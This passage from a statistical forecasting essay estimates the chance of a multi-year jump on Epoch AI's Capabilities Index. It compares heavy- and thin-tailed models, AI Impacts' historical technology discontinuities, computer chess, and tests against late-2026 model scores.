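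The prior matters far more. Someone who starts with 99% on the Gaussian and applies the factor of 2.8 ends up with 2.7% on the lognormal and a five-year probability of about 2 × 10^−7. Scoring predictions doesn't remove this problem, because all twelve predicted steps are small, and a model can get a high weight for predicting ordinary steps well but still be very unreliable at 71 points.

A forecaster might base the prior probability of a power law on other fields. Clauset and colleagues found a power law plausible in 17 of 24 datasets, which suggests a high prior, but they studied those datasets because someone had already suspected a power law. Most of the 17 were also compatible with a lognormal.

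Error rates give at least a minimum weight for the possibility that the preferred model is wrong. Ord and colleagues split the chance that an argument is sound into three parts:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

For calculation errors, they point to hospitals, where about 1–2% of administered drugs involve a dosing error despite the danger to patients. They think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk estimates. A Gaussian forecast of AI jumps is more likely to fail because of its model than because of a calculation error, since nobody has good evidence that a Gaussian holds 45 SDs from the mean. Giving the fitted power law a weight of only 0.1% would raise the probability to 2.3 × 10^−8 per record.

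One objection is that the result is then just a prior opinion multiplied by a number from a curve. Clauset and Woodard reported their three tails separately partly for a similar reason, and also warned that averaging can make intervals look more precise than they are. Someone who sees only "2.3 × 10^−7" can't tell that it depends on a guess of 1%.

A forecaster can meet that complaint by publishing the weights and each model's answer alongside the average. A reader who thinks the power law deserves a weight of 10% instead of 1% can then multiply its contribution by ten. Cui and colleagues argue that the advantage of statistical modelling is that it makes all the assumptions explicit, not necessarily that it is precise.

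Another objection is that doubt about a model could lower the estimated probability as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general but reply that when the calculated probability is extremely low, almost any alternative estimate will be higher.

Using one tail instead of averaging also requires an opinion about how likely each tail is to be right. Anyone who reports 10^−437 as the overall chance of a five-year jump has implicitly given the fitted power law a weight below about 10^−432.

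## How the estimates compare with jumps that have happened

The weights on the different tails are partly a matter of opinion, but two kinds of outside evidence help check them. Some past technologies jumped many years ahead of their trends, and the AI models released after Epoch AI's September table provide a small test of the fitted trend and noise.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers technologies from pyramids to chess programs. The researchers started with inventions that might have caused a sudden jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They found these through their own knowledge, online searches, and suggestions from the public, to whom AI Impacts offered a bounty. For each invention, they chose a metric with historical data, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day.

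They then decided how the metric had been growing before each new data point, usually treating the growth as linear or exponential, and compared the new point with an extrapolation from the previous one. In AI Impacts' example, a metric that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

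AI Impacts recorded every discontinuity of more than ten years' progress and called those of at least 100 years large. It also judged whether each one was robust, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. A jump had to be bigger to count as robust if the earlier data were noisy, short or sparse. This is an informal version of measuring a jump in standard deviations.

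### Ten jumps of more than a century

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, summarises results for 37 trends. Ten events caused robust jumps of more than 100 years, and five caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events beat the extrapolated trend by at least ten years, often by a hundred, but the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to be remarkable. Grace considers some of the data unreliable, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the robust events.

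The table lists the ten largest robust cases, with AI Impacts' estimates of their size.

| Event | Date | Metric | Jump (years of progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
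| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957–58 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
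| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Several of these jumps equal many years of progress because earlier progress was slow. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At such a slow pace, almost any major invention would have equaled hundreds of years of earlier progress. The ECI, by contrast, rises by 14.2 points a year, and its largest step so far was 6.64 points.

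The size of a jump also depends on the metric. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they did so in 1919, years of improvement in speed entered the record at once. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words. The jump of 2,085 years therefore applies only to short messages. The ECI is less affected by this problem because it combines many benchmarks.

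How far the *Great Eastern* jumped ahead depends heavily on the trend used for comparison. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier one, which was roughly 400 years of progress on a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. It was a commercial failure, and Grace's impression is that about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

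Some jumps marked the start of faster progress. Before YBa₂Cu₃O₇, the record temperature for superconductors had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the material's jump of about 57 kelvin equaled 140 years of progress. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate the same jump would equal only ten years of progress.

### Why the cases don't give a frequency

In AI Impacts' detailed statistics, which count 38 trends instead of 37, 20 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were robust jumps of more than a century. AI Impacts chose these trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so 1.4% is not an estimate of the chance that a new AI record will be such a jump. AI Impacts says that its figures give at best a loose upper bound for similar trends.

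AI Impacts found an average of about one large robust jump per thousand years across trends. Pooling the years of all the metrics gives a discontinuity rate of only about 0.02% a year, but that rate depends heavily on how many thousands of years of poor ancient data the researchers include.

AI Impacts thinks the base rate of jumps is extremely low for technologies in general. It wrote this before finishing its investigation, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. It also excluded metrics that start from zero, because by this measure the first unit of any new product is infinitely many years of progress. The later count of 63 events doesn't contradict the low base rate, because the researchers had gone looking for jumps, but it offers little direct support for it.

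The type of metric is a better guide to what to expect from AI. AI Impacts distinguishes features, which are desirable but far from the whole purpose of a technology, from performance proxies, which come close to that purpose. Ship size is a feature, while the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day is a performance proxy. The 16 product features had 73 jumps of more than ten years, including 32 of more than a century, while the six product performance proxies had two jumps of more than ten years and none of more than a century.

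The ECI is closer to a performance proxy, because it combines results on many kinds of task. Developers can push a single feature to an extreme if they sacrifice everything else, as the builders of the *Great Eastern* did, but overall performance is harder to push that far. This is a good reason to expect fewer jumps on the ECI than in the whole collection, though six trends are too few to estimate how many fewer.

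### What history implies about the tails

The historical jumps are strong evidence against using a Gaussian to rule out large jumps in general. For example, nuclear weapons raised explosive power from 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT, a change of 7.7 in the natural logarithm. For that to be even a 5-SD event, a one-SD shock would have to multiply explosive power by nearly five. But explosive power had grown only about fourfold over the previous thousand years, so a Gaussian fitted to that history would have given nuclear weapons a negligible probability.

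The bias in AI Impacts' sample can't explain this. Someone who searches thousands of trends will find many one-in-a-thousand events, but won't find one with a probability of 10^−437. So the sample shows that thin-tailed extrapolation can fail completely, though not how often.

Heavy-tailed estimates are harder to check. AI Impacts' 1.4% figure for jumps of more than a century is also a minimum for jumps of at least ten years in its trends, since those include the longer jumps. The central power law fitted to the ECI steps gives a ten-year jump a probability of 3.1 × 10^−6 per record, about 4,500 times lower than that minimum. Averaging over the possible exponents gives 5.1 × 10^−4, about 27 times lower.

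Selection could account for some or all of that gap. Suppose AI Impacts had found every trend with a large jump, and similar trends outside its collection had none. The 38 trends would then have to come from a pool of about 1,000 for the overall rate to match the average over exponents. That is easy to believe, given how many things people measure. The pool would need about 170,000 trends to match the central power law, which seems high, although Grace notes that one can define arbitrarily many similar trends. The historical record therefore fits the higher estimate better. The lower one could still be right, because AI progress may be steadier than progress in shipbuilding or explosives.

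The sizes of the historical jumps would be a misleading guide to the tail exponent. AI Impacts' statistics include 88 discontinuities of more than ten years (one event can cause several), and 39 of these were at least 100 years. If the sizes followed a single power law, that ratio would imply an exponent of about 0.35, so low that the average jump would be infinite. The ECI steps are strong evidence against such a tail. Seven of them were above 2 points, and with that exponent, all seven would be as small as they were in only about one in 2,900 samples.

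The collection's tail looks heavier than a single technology's for two reasons. People remember the most spectacular inventions best, so the search would have found them more easily than jumps of ten or fifteen years. The trends also progressed at very different rates, so equally impressive inventions can equal very different numbers of years of progress.

### The 2007 jump in computer chess

Chess programs are a closer comparison for AI models than ships or bridges. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates them on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in points into expected results between two players, much as the ECI does for a model and a benchmark. AI Impacts examined the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump of more than ten years, but the 2007 rating was a jump of a bit over five years.

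One such jump in 34 yearly changes is a rate of about 3% a year, but with only one case, the 95% interval is very wide, from about 0.07% to 15%. For the ECI, the central power law gives a five-year jump a chance of about 0.016% a year, which is below this interval. Averaging over exponents gives about 0.8%, which is inside it.

The comparison slightly favours the higher ECI estimates, but the chess figure covers a whole year's improvement, which may include several programs, while the ECI figures count single releases. AI Impacts also used the 2007 jump to illustrate a discontinuity, so it was chosen for its size.

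AI Impacts' other AI case is AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well in a 2012 image-recognition competition. Its improvement in error rate was not a jump of more than ten years. But the earlier trend covered only two years of competition results, so the comparison is weak evidence of how unusual AlexNet was.

### A first test on later models

The trend and noise in Epoch AI's September table come from models released up to June 2026, so they can be tested against later models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, reported that the model had scored 174 on the ECI. The previous record was 169, by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, the other model that Hong puts at the top of the index, later scored about the same as Fable 5.2.

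Epoch AI's September trend line reaches 167.9 points on 9 November. Fable 5.2 was 6.1 points above the line, or 0.43 years ahead. That is far short of a multi-year jump, but more than three times the largest upward deviation among the 13 records used to fit the line.

The simplest test assumes Gaussian noise around the fixed line and treats the line and the noise's SD of 1.16 points as exactly known. Fable 5.2's score is then 5.3 SDs above the line, and the probability of a score at least that high is about 6 × 10^−8, or 1 in 16 million.

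A fairer test allows for having estimated the line and the SD from only 13 records. The distance becomes

(174 − 167.9) / (s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)).

Here s is the estimated SD, n is 13, t is the date of the new model, t̄ is the average date of the records, and S is the sum of squared distances of the record dates from t̄. The last term grows as the forecast moves away from the data, because an error in the slope has a larger effect on the forecast at later dates. For 9 November the square root is 1.22, which reduces the distance from 5.3 to 4.3. Under a Student-t with 11 degrees of freedom, the probability is about 6 × 10^−4, or 1 in 1,700.

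### Epoch AI's prediction interval

That calculation still treats the 13 scores as exact. Epoch AI's prediction interval also allows for errors in the scores, because it refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index. Epoch AI calculates the probability that a new record on date t scores no more than x as

F(x | t) = (1/D) × Σ F_ν((x − a − b·t) / s).

The sum runs over the D = 500 versions, each with its own values of a, b, s and ν. For each version, the calculation works as follows:

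1. Fit a line with starting level a and slope b to the records, and calculate the SD of the residuals, s.
2. Subtract the line's value on date t from x, and divide by s.
3. Look up the probability of a value no higher than this in a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. This is F_ν.

The forecast is the average of the 500 probabilities. The next record has a 5% chance of falling below the 90% interval and a 5% chance of falling above it.

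On 9 November the interval runs from about 164.4 to 173.9. A score of 174 is just above the upper limit, so Epoch AI's method gives it a probability of slightly under 5%. The upper limit is 6.0 points above the central line, while the lower limit is only 3.5 points below it. One likely reason for this asymmetry is that each resampled version can have different records, and a model is more likely to set a record in versions where its score happens to come out high.

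The formula may still slightly understate the uncertainty, because it divides by s alone and omits the factor of 1.22 that allows for fitting a line to so few points. The resampling covers errors in the models' scores, but only part of the uncertainty about which models developers happened to release and when.

The same score is a 1-in-16-million event or about a 1-in-20 event, depending on which uncertainties the forecaster includes. Both calculations model ordinary noise around a straight line, without assuming heavy-tailed shocks.

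### Whether the scale moved

A score of 174 in November may not mean the same as 174 on the September scale, because published scores for the same model differ. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points in an article from before Fable 5.2's release, while Epoch AI's November newsletter gives it 169. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose from 161.06 in the September table to 162 in Lee's article.

The extra 3 points could come from new results for GPT-6 Astra or from a refit of the whole index, since an earlier refit moved o3 by almost as much. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model can enter the index with as few as four benchmark results, so its first score may change as Epoch AI adds more. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

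If the November fit had also raised Fable 5.2's score by 3 points, its score on the September scale would be about 171. The table shows how this would change the test and includes the calendar-time random walk with Gaussian shocks, which treats each gain as permanent and starts from Claude Fable 5's June score.

| Method | Chance of 174 or more | Chance of 171 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian around a fixed line, line and SD treated as known | 6 × 10^−8 | 0.4% |
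| Student-t, line and SD estimated | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| Gaussian random walk, drift and SD treated as known | 4% | 22% |
| Epoch AI's method | Just under 5% | Inside the 90% interval |

Fable 5.2 is much less surprising at 171. A score of 174 could be anything from 173.5 to 174.5 before rounding, and the Gaussian probability differs more than 100-fold between those two scores.

Fable 5.2 is also the most extreme of several new records, so testing it alone exaggerates the surprise. GPT-6 Astra was much closer to the trend, which rose from 165.2 on 1 September to 167.9 on 9 November. Allowing for three or four new records would make the probabilities in the table a few times higher. That matters for the Student-t result, but a probability of 6 × 10^−8 would still be tiny.

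### What the new scores say about the tail

Taken at face value, the score of 174 is good evidence against the simplest thin-tailed model, a Gaussian that treats the line and SD as known. The score is about 2,000 times more probable under a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same line and SD. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who had given the Student-t a 1% chance would now give it about 96%.

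Gaussian shocks explain the score about as well as Student-t shocks with 3 degrees of freedom when the trend line and standard deviation are treated as estimates. The evidence therefore counts against treating the trend and noise as precisely known, but it doesn't show that the shocks are heavy-tailed.

The score also affects the choice between a fixed line and a random walk. The order of the first twelve steps had modestly favoured the fixed line. If the trend is steady and the scale hasn't changed, Fable 5.2's score is about 50 times more probable under the random walk, even after accounting for the fact that both models' parameters are estimated. At 171 points, the factor is only about 3. GPT-6.2 Astra's similar score makes it less likely that Fable 5.2's was a fluke, but both scores come from the same index and may share an error.

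Progress may instead have accelerated. A line through only the last seven records in the September table rises by 18.3 points a year and would have reached 170.9 on 9 November, which halves Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. As with Claude Mythos Preview, later records will help show whether this was a one-off gain or part of a steeper trend.

None of this settles the odds of a five-year jump, which would be almost 12 times as large as Fable 5.2's deviation from the trend. The step from GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2 makes this clear. Both scores come from the same newsletter, so the gain of 5 points avoids mixing an old fit with a new one. The distributions fitted to the original twelve steps give the following probabilities:

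| Distribution of steps | Step of at least 5 points | Five-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3% | 10^−437 |
| Power law | 4% | 2.3 × 10^−5 |
| Lognormal | 10% | 6.9 × 10^−6 |
| Exponential | 10% | 5 × 10^−15 |

A 5-point step is plausible under all four tail assumptions, so seeing one barely helps a forecaster choose between them. The thin-tailed exponential gives it a higher probability than the power law does.

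Adding the new 5-point step to the original twelve lowers the power-law exponent from 2.85 to 2.37 and raises the probability of a five-year jump about sixfold, to 1.3 × 10^−4 per record. The Gaussian estimate rises to 10^−367, which is still effectively zero. Including the autumn's smaller records would change both figures again, but the gap between the two estimates would remain enormous.

### When the process itself changes

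All of these tests assume that future steps will come from the same process as past ones. Fitted noise describes only that process, so it can't give the odds of a jump from a new one, such as AI systems greatly speeding up their own research. For example, no amount of data on improvements in chemical explosives would have shown how large the gain from nuclear fission would be. AI Impacts responds to the argument that self-improving AI would cause a jump by saying that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and powerful enough to dominate events. It would find the argument stronger if quantitative models of the loop predicted very fast growth. A forecaster who wants to include this possibility therefore has to estimate separately how likely such a process is and how large its steps would be.
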